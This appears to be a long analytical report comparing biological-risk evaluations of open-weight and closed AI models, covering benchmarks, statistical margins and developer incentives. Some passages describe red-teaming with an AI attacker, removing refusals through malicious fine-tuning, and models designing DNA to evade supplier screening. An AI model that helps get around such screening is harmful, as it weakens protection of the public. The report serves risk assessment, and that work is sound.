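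The missing work on refusals probably made little difference, because CWM refused none of the biology questions. Refusals had hidden gpt-oss's knowledge on OpenAI's long written questions. Additional training and tools could have made more difference. When Meta gave the models a literature-search tool for LitQA2, a test of facts from particular scientific papers, their scores rose dramatically and passed the expert baseline. Meta did not give them such a tool for the SecureBio tests, so those scores may understate what a person could get from CWM with a search engine.

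### Reflection's Beam

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger model (501 billion parameters) and uses a more recent baseline. Reflection ran the same biology tests on Beam and 12 other open-weight models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.8 Max, Muse Glimmer and gpt-oss-120b. It used each model's highest reasoning setting and ran every test three times.

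| Test | Beam | Beam's rank of 13 | Highest score | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, second version, text only | 52% | Tied for 3rd | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 21.1% |
| HPCT | 61% | 1st | 61% (Beam) | 31% |
| MBCT | 48.5% | 8th | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 33% |
| WCB | 37.9% | 8th | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 14% |

Beam did best on the two tests closest to dangerous work and was in the middle of the field on general biology. The exact ranks mean little, because the top five models on the HPCT are within one percentage point of each other, and a single question is worth a full point. On tests of about this size, Meta's confidence intervals extended six to nine points either way. The scores do show that Beam belongs to the leading group on pathogen work, and several models in that group were already public.

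Beam's 52% on the VCT is also not comparable with the 52.0% that SecureBio measured for GPT-5.5. Reflection tested Beam on 107 text questions from a revised version of the test released in July 2026, while SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on the original version with its images.

On the HPCT, the 13 models in Reflection's report scored between 48.3% and 61%. The strongest open model in Meta's comparison scored 48.1%, just below the lowest score in Reflection's report. The two companies may have used slightly different releases of the test. Even so, a developer making the same marginal argument as Meta could now publish a considerably more capable model.

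Reflection makes that argument explicitly. Its framework rates a model's biological risk as Limited if the model does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence or materially expand the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models". The definition does not quantify "material" or set a limit on absolute capability. Reflection rated Beam as Limited because the model's abilities "fall within the existing field", and also cited practical barriers to an attack that lie outside the model.

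The rating also draws on two DNA-design tasks from SecureBio's ABC-Bench, which Reflection had models work on as agents. Beam came eleventh on both. One measures whether a model can get a design past the kind of screening that DNA suppliers use. Beam averaged 27.9% on it, but when Reflection counted only the best of three attempts at each design, Beam's score rose to 51.6% and its rank to fifth. The average is probably the fairer measure for a novice, who may not be able to tell a good attempt from a bad one, while the best-of-three score seems more relevant for a trained person who can. There were only ten designs, and nobody ordered or made any DNA.

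Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus. Seventeen of the plans scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one Kimi user, who scored 56, accounts for most of the difference.

Reflection concludes from this that neither model gives novices material uplift, although it acknowledges the result is not statistically significant. The trial had no group working without AI, so it compares two models but does not measure uplift directly. It is also too small to rule out occasional success. If one novice in five could write a good plan with Beam, a group of ten would include no such novice about 11% of the time. The Kimi user who scored 56 suggests that a model might help a few people a lot and most people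 not at all.

### Whether Reflection tested a modified Beam

Reflection reports biology results only for versions of Beam that could still refuse, not for a helpful-only version or one with extra biology training. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open release. Neither Beam nor CWM would meet that standard on biology.

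This matters more for Beam than for CWM because Beam is more likely to refuse. On BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal test, Beam declined 64.6% of the requests it was supposed to decline, second only to Muse Glimmer. Reflection counts this in Beam's favour, which is right for people who use the model as released. But Reflection has not shown what Beam can do on hazardous requests once a user has removed the refusals.

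The four knowledge tests give a partial answer, since models are willing to answer most of the questions. Beam refused 4.9% of the WCB questions, and leaving those out raises its score by only about two points. Reflection did not count refusals separately on the VCT, HPCT or MBCT, where a refusal scores as a wrong answer. The models also took all four tests without web search or other tools, so Beam's 61% on the HPCT is better read as a measure of what it knows unaided than of the most someone could get from it.

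Three of the models tested on the WCB, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, also served as the jury that decided whether each written answer was correct. If models tend to favour answers like their own, this would have raised the competitors' scores and made Beam look like less of an advance. Reflection's other three knowledge tests have fixed answer keys, so this problem can't affect them.

### Outside tests of Beam

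Three outside companies, Gray Swan, Handshake and Mercor, tested Beam or a related model on biology. A fourth, Irregular, tested only the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Gray Swan used Shade, an AI attacker trained to elicit harmful help from other models. For each biology scenario, Shade could make up to 200 attempts to obtain operational information about one step of an attack. An attempt succeeded if the answer earned at least 13 of 18 points on a rubric, so a vague reply would not count. Reflection reports that attempts rarely succeeded, and that Shade succeeded at least once in fewer than half of the scenarios. It reports 50 scenarios, but its counts by subject add up to 150. Perhaps the counts describe a larger pool from which Gray Swan drew the 50.

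"Fewer than half" could still mean many successes, and these came from conversation alone. Gray Swan's test is informative about a hosted version of Beam and about casual users, but much less so about the attacker OpenAI had in mind for gpt-oss, who would retrain the model instead of relying on prompts.

Handshake spent 1,000 hours and Mercor 500 hours on red-teaming, which means trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Biological weapons were one of 13 subjects, which also included copyright and self-harm. The testers worked on variants of what Reflection calls the alignment and safety teacher, one of two models whose behaviour it combined to produce Beam. In Reflection's general safety tests, combining them reduced refusals of harmful requests by a relative 4.4%, so the red-teamers probably tested a slightly more cautious model than the public received.

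None of this outside work repeated the capability benchmarks. SecureBio wrote the tests behind most of Beam's biology scores, but Reflection ran them itself. SecureBio had helped with the testing of gpt-oss.

### How much outsiders can check

Because the weights are open, outsiders can test CWM or Beam without asking the developer for access. Meta makes this easier by publishing its prompts and settings, and three of the benchmarks it used (WMDP, BioLP-Bench and LAB-Bench) are public. Outsiders could also do the fine-tuning that Meta and Reflection left out.

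The most important tests are harder to repeat because SecureBio keeps several of them private, but developers' use of the same tests allows a rough cross-check. Meta measured 40.7% for the released gpt-oss on the text-only VCT, and the transcribed chart in OpenAI's study shows 42.2% for the helpful-only version. The two companies had no obvious reason to coordinate, so the similar results make both sets of scores more believable.

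No such check exists for Meta's two proxy tests, which only Meta has reported using and which it designed to come closest to the work of a real attack. Readers have to trust that the questions are hard in the right places and that the harmless organisms are good stand-ins for the dangerous ones. Reflection's trial raises a similar problem, because its graders left several key steps out of the scoring rubric so that the rubric would not be dangerous. This seems sensible, but it means even a reader with the rubric could not tell how close a plan scoring 56 came to being workable.

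Reflection says it will release more evaluation material in the weeks after launch, starting with its general tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. Casper and colleagues report that some other major open-weight developers do not consistently promise legal protection to researchers who test their safeguards in good faith, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in the researchers' way.

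## Why a developer's comparison of its own model is weak evidence

OpenAI, Meta and Reflection each concluded that its open-weight model would add little biological risk. Each company built the model, chose the models to compare it with, ran most of the tests and decided what counted as passing. The conclusions could still be right, and some of these choices made them harder to reach. To judge a comparison, a reader has to work out whether each choice made the company's conclusion easier or harder to reach.

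gpt-oss is the best-documented case. OpenAI claimed that the model stays below o3, and therefore below the High threshold, and that it adds little to other open models. A flaw in the testing can undermine one of these claims and leave the other alone.

### Unequal effort

OpenAI maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the open competitors, so the published gap between them is probably too large. This bias works against OpenAI, which was trying to show that gpt-oss was not far ahead. Wallace and colleagues expect most differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss, and infer that a competitor that still outscores it is more capable.

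OpenAI also made a more even comparison, testing the released gpt-oss without a browser against the other open models as released. On most tests, at least one competitor scored at or near gpt-oss. This is OpenAI's best reply to the charge of unequal treatment, although it covers only unmodified models, which a determined attacker would modify.

Too little effort on gpt-oss itself would be a more serious problem, because it would make both of OpenAI's claims look stronger than they are.

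| Feature of the testing | Claim that gpt-oss stays below o3 | Claim that gpt-oss adds little to other open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the open competitors | No effect | Harder to support |
| OpenAI gave o3 no extra biology training | Harder to support | No effect |
| OpenAI may have got less from gpt-oss than an attacker could | Easier to support | Easier to support |

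Wallace and colleagues list three reasons why they may have missed some of the model's ability:

- Their training data was fairly small and covered the relevant skills incompletely.
- Their tools were basic. Other researchers have improved results by splitting a task among several agents, and specialist software or a combination of different models might also help.
- Many harmful capabilities depend on knowledge more than reasoning, so further training on large amounts of text, including documents that OpenAI had filtered out, might add more than reinforcement learning did.

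OpenAI has some evidence that training on more biology text might bring no quick gain. Its o4-mini had about twice as much biology-related training data as gpt-oss, yet the two scored about the same on biology when neither refused to answer. But this comparison seems to concern general biology data, so it is weaker evidence about the hazardous documents that OpenAI removed.

Neither the extra biology training nor taking the most common of many answers added much in OpenAI's tests. This suggests that the model had no large hidden ability that those methods could bring out, but it can't rule out gains from other methods. In the cybersecurity part of its model card, OpenAI describes its results as likely lower bounds, because better tools or elicitation could raise them substantially. The same must be true in biology. OpenAI set out to estimate a worst case, but its result is only the worst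 that one team achieved by the summer of 2025. The weights are still available, and the tools and training methods that people can apply to them keep improving.

### Which competitors, and from when

A model's marginal risk depends on which other models are already available when it is assessed. If OpenAI had finished testing gpt-oss before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, it would have reported a larger lead on some tests, even though gpt-oss would have been the same model. A developer could lower its model's marginal risk by waiting for a competitor to release one first.

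OpenAI replies that marginal risk should be measured against the newest available models, and that leaving them out would have been misleading. That seems right, because comparing gpt-oss only with older models would have overstated what it added. Updating the baseline made the estimate more accurate, though also more convenient for OpenAI.

It is harder to compare a model fairly with several competitors than with one. In OpenAI's study, the best open competitor differed from test to test. A skilled attacker could download all three competitors and use each for what it does best. A novice probably wouldn't know which to trust for which task, and for that person a baseline that combines the competitors' best results is too high.

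Luck further raises the highest competitor score. If three equally good models take a 52-question test, the highest of their scores will on average be about six percentage points above their true ability. With 12 competitors and 100 questions, as in some of Reflection's comparisons, the figure is about eight points. Both figures assume that the models' errors are independent, but the models answer the same questions, so the real effect is smaller. Adding competitors still makes a new release look more ordinary.

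The human baselines also vary. In the model card, OpenAI compares virology scores with a human average of 40% on an older set of questions, while Wallace and colleagues use 22% on the VCT. OpenAI calls the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA the experts' "consensus" score in one document and their 80th percentile in the other. Only 19 scientists took that test, so the 80th percentile is roughly the fourth-best score. On TroubleshootingBench, which 12 experts took, it is roughly the third-best. Replacing one or two people could move either baseline by several points.

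### A threshold the developer sets and judges

The published comparison can show at most that gpt-oss is no more capable than o3. To conclude that gpt-oss is below the High threshold, readers also have to accept OpenAI's earlier rating of o3. OpenAI wrote that threshold and was rating its own model.

OpenAI placed o3 below its High threshold, but the comparison is less reassuring the closer o3 was to that threshold. On July 17, 2025, 19 days before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI published its safety report on ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High. Wallace and colleagues did not use ChatGPT Agent as a baseline, so readers cannot see how far gpt-oss falls short of it.

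ProtocolQA is the one original biology test on which o3 missed its expert baseline, and the size of that miss depends on an ordinary choice about where to set the baseline. On the transcribed scores, o3 got about 39%, well below OpenAI's baseline of 54% but close to the median expert's 42%. Had OpenAI used the median, as SecureBio does for its molecular biology test, o3 would have missed by three points on a test with a margin of error of about nine. It would then have been either borderline or above the baseline on all four tests. The fine-tuned gpt-oss, at about 28%, would still have been clearly below the median expert. The direct evidence that gpt-oss is weak at finding protocol errors therefore holds up better than the argument that relies on o3.

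METR could not determine whether the threshold was set at the right level. OpenAI had asked it to check that the reasons for the criteria were clear and that OpenAI had gathered the evidence properly. It did not ask METR to check whether those reasons were valid. OpenAI told METR that it makes its decisions through "a holistic process".

Relying on an overall judgement instead of a published pass mark is defensible, because no single score can show whether a novice could make a weapon, and developers might train or test towards a published mark. But outsiders cannot tell a careful judgement from one that suits the developer. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because a developer that corrects a rating after release cannot recall the model. This is a reason to want a wider margin below the threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones.

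### What outsiders can repeat

Outside researchers can download gpt-oss but can't repeat the study, because OpenAI has not released the fine-tuned models or its own training data, and most of the questions are private. Wallace and colleagues presented the study at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, whose reviewers could assess the method from the paper but couldn't have rerun the study.

Outsiders can still fine-tune gpt-oss themselves, but their results could hardly confirm OpenAI's worst-case estimate, though they could refute it. If another team got much higher scores than OpenAI, that would show the estimate was too low. If it got lower scores, the most likely explanation would be that it had less skill, data or computing power.

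Readers also have to trust the study's grading. OpenAI had a version of its own o1-preview without the usual safeguards mark the long written answers, and checked the marking against a biosecurity expert's. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, marked ProtocolQA. If these models give higher marks to answers written in the style of other OpenAI models, they will have marked gpt-oss and o3 too generously and the open competitors too harshly. That would exaggerate gpt-oss's lead over other open models, which is another bias toward caution. The effect on the comparison with o3 is harder to guess.

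OpenAI has good reasons for the secrecy. Publishing the questions would let them leak into other models' training data, and some of the long answers would be dangerous to publish. Publishing the fine-tuned weights would release the model the study was meant to assess. These reasons are strong for the weights and the hazardous answers, but weaker for details such as the number of attempts per question or the pattern of right and wrong answers, which would not help an attacker. Casper and colleagues argue that studying open-weight risk rigorously requires openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

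### How small a difference the tests can detect

A benchmark score is an estimate. With a different set of equally hard questions, the same model would score somewhat differently. For questions with right and wrong answers, the usual 95% margin of error is

**margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)**

where p is the proportion correct and n is the number of questions. For a model that gets half of 52 questions right, the margin is about 14 points either way. The margin for the difference between two such models is larger, because both scores are uncertain. If the scores are independent, it is √2 times as large, or about 19 points.

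| Test | Questions | Margin for one model at 50% | Margin for the difference between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 52 | ±14 points | ±19 points |
| VCT, text only | 101 | ±10 | ±14 |
| ProtocolQA, OpenAI's version | 108 | ±9 | ±13 |
| MBCT | 200 | ±7 | ±10 |
| VCT, full | 322 | ±5 | ±8 |

Many of the differences in developers' reports are smaller than this margin of error. For example, OpenAI estimated that the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat DeepSeek R1 with browsing by 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests. Averaging several tests narrows the margin of error, but if the estimate comes from the HPCT, MBCT and WCB, it is still around eight points.

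These margins are too wide in one respect, because they are calculated as if the two models had answered different questions, when both answered the same ones. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Two unrelated models that each score 50% would disagree in this way on about 26 of 52 questions. If the two models disagree on only 10, the margin for the difference falls from 19 points to about 12. To make this paired comparison, an outsider needs to know which questions each model got right, but Wallace and colleagues publish only overall scores.

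OpenAI reports that gpt-oss beat every open competitor on TroubleshootingBench by a statistically significant margin. This is hard to explain even with a paired test, which compares models question by question, because on the transcribed scores gpt-oss led DeepSeek R1 by about seven points, or four questions. Suppose each model answered each question once and gpt-oss got four right that DeepSeek missed, with none the other way round. Two equally good models would produce a split that uneven one time in eight, which is well short of significance.

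The likely explanation is that each model answered every question several times. A score of 25.7% is not a whole number of questions out of 52, which also suggests that the scores are averages. For the cybersecurity tests, Wallace and colleagues say they calculated the margin by resampling the attempts at each question while keeping the questions fixed. For biology, they say only that they used bootstrapping, the general name for this kind of method. If they kept the questions fixed there too, the result shows that gpt-oss is better at these 52 questions, but not necessarily at laboratory troubleshooting in general.

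OpenAI could have compared the two models on more questions, since that comparison doesn't need human answers. The experts wrote three questions for each protocol, or 156 in all, but OpenAI tested the models on only one per protocol because human experts had answered only those. With all 156, the unpaired margin of error would have been about 11 points, or slightly more because questions about the same protocol are related.

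In assessing marginal risk, "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference". If a new model were really ten points better than its best competitor, an unpaired comparison would find a significant difference less than one time in five with 52 questions, and nearly three times in four with 322. A developer that hopes to report no significant advance is therefore more likely to get that result with a small test.

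To show that two models are equivalent, a developer has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole margin of error around the measured difference falls within that limit. Even if two models both scored exactly 50%, ruling out a difference of more than five points would take about 770 questions, or about 300 if the models disagreed on only a fifth of them. In OpenAI's study, none of the biology tests with a published size has that many questions.

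OpenAI did not claim strict equivalence, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that wide margins make it hard to establish. OpenAI can also reply that it looked at eight tests, and that a large advance would probably have appeared on most of them. This is a reasonable argument against a large jump but a much weaker one against a gain of five or ten points, and small gains matter if there are many of them.

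### How small steps add up

Suppose the best open model scores 30% on a test, and six developers then release models in turn, each scoring four points higher than the last. Each gain looks marginal, but together they raise the best score by 24 points, to 54%. If human experts score 40%, the third model passes them at 42%, but its developer's marginal comparison would show only a four-point gain over the previous model.

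This trend is harder to notice because a four-point step is well within the eight-point margin, even on 322 questions, so all six developers could report no significant difference. If each release were compared with the original model instead, the increase would become significant at about the second release on the 322-question test and at about the fifth on a 52-question test.

Wallace and colleagues warned about this kind of creep, and their warning already applies to gpt-oss, which Meta and Reflection now include in their baselines. Reflection's definition of Limited risk has no upper limit, so it would allow the creep to continue indefinitely.

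A developer could reply that it can't stop the series alone. If the sixth developer keeps its model private, the best available model scores 50% instead of 54%, and someone else may soon publish a better one anyway. This is a good argument for any single developer, but all six can make it, so nobody is responsible for the 24-point increase. Each developer also influences the others, because they can cite its model as evidence that a slightly stronger one would change little.

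A fixed ceiling on capability would prevent this gradual increase, but once anyone publishes a model above the ceiling, the ceiling restrains only the developers that choose to respect it. It is also unclear how much risk 24 points represent. The risk could be small if the remaining obstacles are physical, or large if the later models are reliable enough for a novice to follow and the earlier ones were not. Adding up the steps shows that capability has grown by more than any developer reported, but estimating the probability of harm requires other evidence.

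### Who gains from which answer

A company that wants to release a model gains from a low estimate of its risk. This incentive can bias the comparison even if nobody falsifies anything, because the developer decides which competitors to include, when to stop fine-tuning, which tests to average and which of its reviewers' requests to turn down. Each decision has several defensible options, and people with a release date in mind may drift towards those that lower the estimate.

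Selection probably also skews the published comparisons. A developer whose tests showed a large increase in risk would presumably delay the release or keep the model closed. The comparisons published with open weights will therefore be mostly reassuring, and some will cover models that passed by luck.

OpenAI's response to METR's recommendations is some evidence of how it handled this conflict. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the seven recommendations for getting better performance out of the model, which were more likely to make gpt-oss look dangerous than safe. It implemented only two of the six recommendations for additional tests, though the 14-day limit on the work may partly explain that.

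All three companies that judged their own open models to add little biological risk have a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions on open weights, and have campaigned publicly against such restrictions. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American ones, prompted the industry's letter in defence of open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter on July 24, 2026, with 25 signatories (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*), but OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Meta and Reflection, according to Microsoft's *Open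 Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which gives the full text.

The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that more people will find and fix a model's weaknesses if more people can examine it. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Their example of attackers and defenders comes from cybersecurity, and the letter does not mention biology.

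Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on July 27. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing to prevent biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He disputed the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he fears the opposite, because a capable model might help someone produce a weapon quickly, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. He called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

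Anthropic has interests here too. Critics had accused it of trying to protect its closed models from cheaper competitors. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes it as the only frontier lab that declined to sign, as it headed towards a possible trillion-dollar stock market listing. A high estimate of the risk from open models would strengthen the case for rules that burden its competitors, possibly including mandatory testing, because a model that anyone can modify is harder to certify as safe than one behind a filter. However, Amodei rejected the measure that would have protected his company most directly.

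These interests don't depend only on whether a developer's models are open or closed. OpenAI earns its money mainly from closed models, but it also released gpt-oss for free and signed the letter. A developer of closed models may benefit when other companies' models are rated as high-risk, but a high rating for its own model means expensive safeguards. A developer's interest in a claim is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

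The commercial dispute rests on a disagreement about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. If restrictions must wait for demonstrated harm, a developer can release a model after a comparison finds no significant difference, even if the test was too small to detect one. If the developer must first show that the model is safe, as Amodei's proposal implies, the same result means it needs to run a better test before release.

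In the United States, a developer's own comparison may currently be the only assessment an open model gets before release. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, though little about the programme is public.

### What only the developer can do

Even so, a developer can run tests that an outside group usually can't. OpenAI tested gpt-oss while it could still withhold the model, whereas most outsiders can start only once the weights are public. It had a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, which nobody else can download. It also had the training system behind its reasoning models, biology data from experts, and staff who knew how gpt-oss had been made.

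These advantages make it more believable that gpt-oss really was weak at finding errors in protocols. A team with some of the best training methods in the industry built data for that exact skill, and the model still scored far below the experts. Few attackers could have done better in 2025. The same low score would have been much weaker evidence if it had come from an outside group that had tried only a few prompts.

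The argument holds only if a developer uses its advantages. Neither Meta nor Reflection reported biology results for a maliciously fine-tuned model, so the low or middling scores of CWM and Beam are weaker evidence of what an attacker could get from them, however much expertise the companies had.

A developer's evidence is also stronger when it suggests that the model is dangerous. OpenAI had no commercial reason to exaggerate the fine-tuned model's high score on long questions about biological threats or its lead in troubleshooting laboratory work, and better methods could only raise those scores. But a finding that a model can't do something is only as reliable as the developer's effort to get the model to do it.

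## Independent benchmark comparisons of open and closed models

Outside testers have less reason than developers to prefer a low estimate of a model's risk, but they have more trouble getting access. A closed model's filters may block the questions that matter most, so a tester usually needs its developer to switch them off before comparing it with an open model.

OpenAI tested open and closed models side by side on biological tasks for SecureBio twice in 2026. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND have also made such comparisons. The American and British governments' AI testing bodies have compared the two kinds of model, but mostly on cyberattacks.

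Testers express the gap in percentage points or in months. A six-month lag means an open model performs about as well as the best closed models did six months before its release.

### Scores on SecureBio's knowledge tests

SecureBio (2026) had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, and compared GPT-5.5 with leading open and closed models. The later version scored 52.0% on the VCT, 64.7% on the HPCT, 56.2% on the MBCT and 53.2% on the WCB. Only Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4, all closed models, scored higher on any of these tests. Each refused some questions on the test where it scored higher, and SecureBio left those questions out of that model's score. No open model that SecureBio had tested by April 2026 matched GPT-5.5 on any of the four tests.

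SecureBio's published margins for these scores, 0.2 to 0.6 points, come from running the same questions at least ten times. They show how consistent the model is, not how well it would do on different questions.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited set of organisations on June 26, 2026, did better again. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it scored about 54% on the VCT, 60% on the MBCT and 68% on the WCB when it worked without Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. SecureBio puts the WCB result about nine points above GPT-5.5's, which implies roughly 59% for GPT-5.5 rather than the 53.2% in SecureBio's April report. That difference of about six points is ten times the published margin. SecureBio may have retested the released version or changed the marking.

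Reflection ran versions of the same tests on 13 open models for its Beam report. Comparing the best open model's score with the better of the two OpenAI models' scores gives a rough idea of the gap.

| Test | Best open model, tested by Reflection | OpenAI model, tested by SecureBio | Gap | Margin of error for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPCT (high-concern pathogens) | 61% (Beam) | 64.7% (GPT-5.5) | 4 points | ±13 |
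| MBCT (general laboratory methods) | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | about 60% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 1 point | ±10 |
| WCB (rare specialist knowledge) | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 20 points | ±14 |

The margins are approximate and assume that the models' errors are independent. On the first two tests, the gap is too small to distinguish from chance. The WCB gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If SecureBio's marker was more generous than Reflection's jury of models, that would account for some of the 20 points. Taking the best of 13 open models also makes open models look a little stronger than they are.

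The table leaves out the VCT because Reflection used the revised, text-only version, so GLM-5.2's 56.4% on that version can't be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 54%.

Measured in months, Kimi K3 also appears to lag further behind closed models on the WCB than on the MBCT. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. On the MBCT, which tests general laboratory methods, it scored three points above the April version of GPT-5.5 and about level with GPT-5.6 Sol, so it lagged by about three months at most. On the WCB, which tests rare specialist knowledge, it scored eight points below GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, suggesting a lag of seven months or more. However, eight points is within the margin of error, and GPT-5.2 refused about 16% of the WCB questions. If those refusals count as wrong answers, GPT-5.2's score falls to about 47%, level with Kimi K3's.

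This pattern makes some sense because textbooks, manuals and forums cover ordinary laboratory methods thoroughly, and any developer with a large collection of text can train on them. Knowledge that only a few specialists have is harder to obtain, so a company that can pay experts for data may have an advantage.

### Biological work by AI agents

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including two open ones, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It tested them as agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser and a programming environment over many steps to finish a task. Most of the team works at SecureBio.

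The benchmark has three tasks, all related to obtaining a piece of DNA:

- In Fragment Design, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a commercial supplier could make and a laboratory could join together.
- In Screening Evasion, it tries to design pieces that the screening used by DNA suppliers would not recognise.
- In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes the code for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA.

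Software checks each submission against fixed criteria and gives partial credit, which avoids the WCB's marking problem. Each model made ten attempts at each task, and the scores exclude refused attempts.

| Model | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | Refused every attempt | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100%, but refused at least half | Refused every attempt | 90% |
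| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5 (open) | 76% | 57% | 57% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| Human experts, average | 33% | 22% | 20% |

On every task, both open models beat the average expert but trailed the best closed model. The best open model scored 18 points below Gemini on Fragment Design, 21 below on Screening Evasion and 27 below on the robot task. The robot scores are the least certain because Kimi K2.5's result has a standard error of 11 points, so its gap to Gemini could be from about 5 to nearly 50 points. Kimi K2.5 tied with GPT-5.4 on that task.

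Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, before either open model. It still beat both by about 20 points on Fragment Design, but it scored below both on the other two tasks. Depending on the task, open models therefore appear either far behind a leading closed model from the previous year or already ahead of it.

#### How good the experts were

Liu and colleagues report that every model outperformed the median expert. The experts had a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, plus at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI.

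The published figures are enough to work out roughly what each of the 12 experts who attempted Fragment Design scored. Kimi K2.5 scored 75% and outscored seven of them (58%), while Qwen3.5 scored 76% and outscored eleven (92%). Four experts must therefore have scored about 75%. Claude's perfect score did not beat the twelfth expert, who must also have had a perfect score. These five results account for the group's 33% average, so the other seven experts must have scored zero or close to it.

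The median expert got almost nothing right, so a model could score higher with a mediocre answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the format probably lowered the experts' scores. Biologists normally design fragments with dedicated software or by hand, not by writing a program, and some of the experts made coding errors. The comparison between models doesn't have this problem, since all of them routinely write code.

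#### From simulation to the laboratory

The robot task normally runs in a simulator. Liu and colleagues also tried it on a real robot, with code written by OpenAI's o4-mini. A person loaded the code and passed back any error messages, and the model corrected the code until it ran. The DNA assembled correctly in all three experiments.

The model did better on the real robot than in the simulator. Liu and colleagues think this is because it did not always check its own work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory it kept getting error messages until the code worked. If the same is true of open models, Kimi K2.5 might do better than its 73% when a user pastes in a few error messages. However, the experiment used a standard commercial kit, and joining DNA is only one of many steps.

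#### What refusals do to the gap

Liu and colleagues worded the Screening Evasion task to hide its purpose. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still detected the risk and refused every attempt. The two open models seldom refused. A person seeking this kind of help would have got more from Qwen3.5 than from any of those three closed models, regardless of the closed models' capabilities.

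But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which is also closed, seldom refused and scored 21 points higher than Qwen3.5. On this task at least, the most helpful model for someone with bad intentions was a closed one.

Closed models have since improved at this task. SecureBio tested a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which found a known method that got past one commercial screening program on most attempts, a new record. SecureBio adds that the method would be inconvenient in practice. The version intended for launch refused the task outright. Newer open models do not always score higher. Reflection measured an average of 27.9% for Beam on its version of the task, well below what Liu and colleagues measured for Kimi K2.5, although the two set-ups may have differed.

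SecureBio has not relied only on benchmarks to test closed models. Three of its scientists spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5 by hand and comparing it with GPT-5.4. Its experts also found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks", though the model still needed human judgement. A similar session with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 would be valuable because it would provide experts' direct opinions on how useful those models are.

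### Tests on which the ranking changes

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) studied for RAND whether an agent could choose the right biological software and get it running. Biologists use this specialist software to predict how proteins behave and to design new ones, and it normally takes some training to operate.

One part of the study consists of questions, some general and some about particular design problems. In the other part, RAND gave agents two real tools and simple practice tasks. An agent had to navigate a tool's code, work out what information it needed and carry out basic operations. Lee and colleagues found that agents could manage these first steps, which could make the tools accessible to people with less expertise.

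The biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reports that the most successful of the seven agents RAND tested was an open one, Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Leading models picked a suitable tool about 80% of the time but repeatedly failed when they had to combine their choices into a complete piece of work. Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks, and RAND did not try to get around the refusals. Grok did badly, largely because of trivial misunderstandings, such as not realising that the user was happy to run the software on an ordinary processor.

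GLM-5.1's first place therefore shows that an open model was the most useful of the seven as released, but not that it was the most capable. Some of its strongest competitors hardly took part, and another failed because of problems that a human user could have fixed in one message.

GLM's next version, GLM-5.2, did much worse on a different test, OpenAI's GeneBench-Pro, which has 129 problems in computational biology, mostly genomics. The agent gets a short description and a quantity to estimate, and must make a series of decisions in which one plausible mistake makes every later step wrong. According to *Five Things*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems and GLM-5.2 ranked very low.

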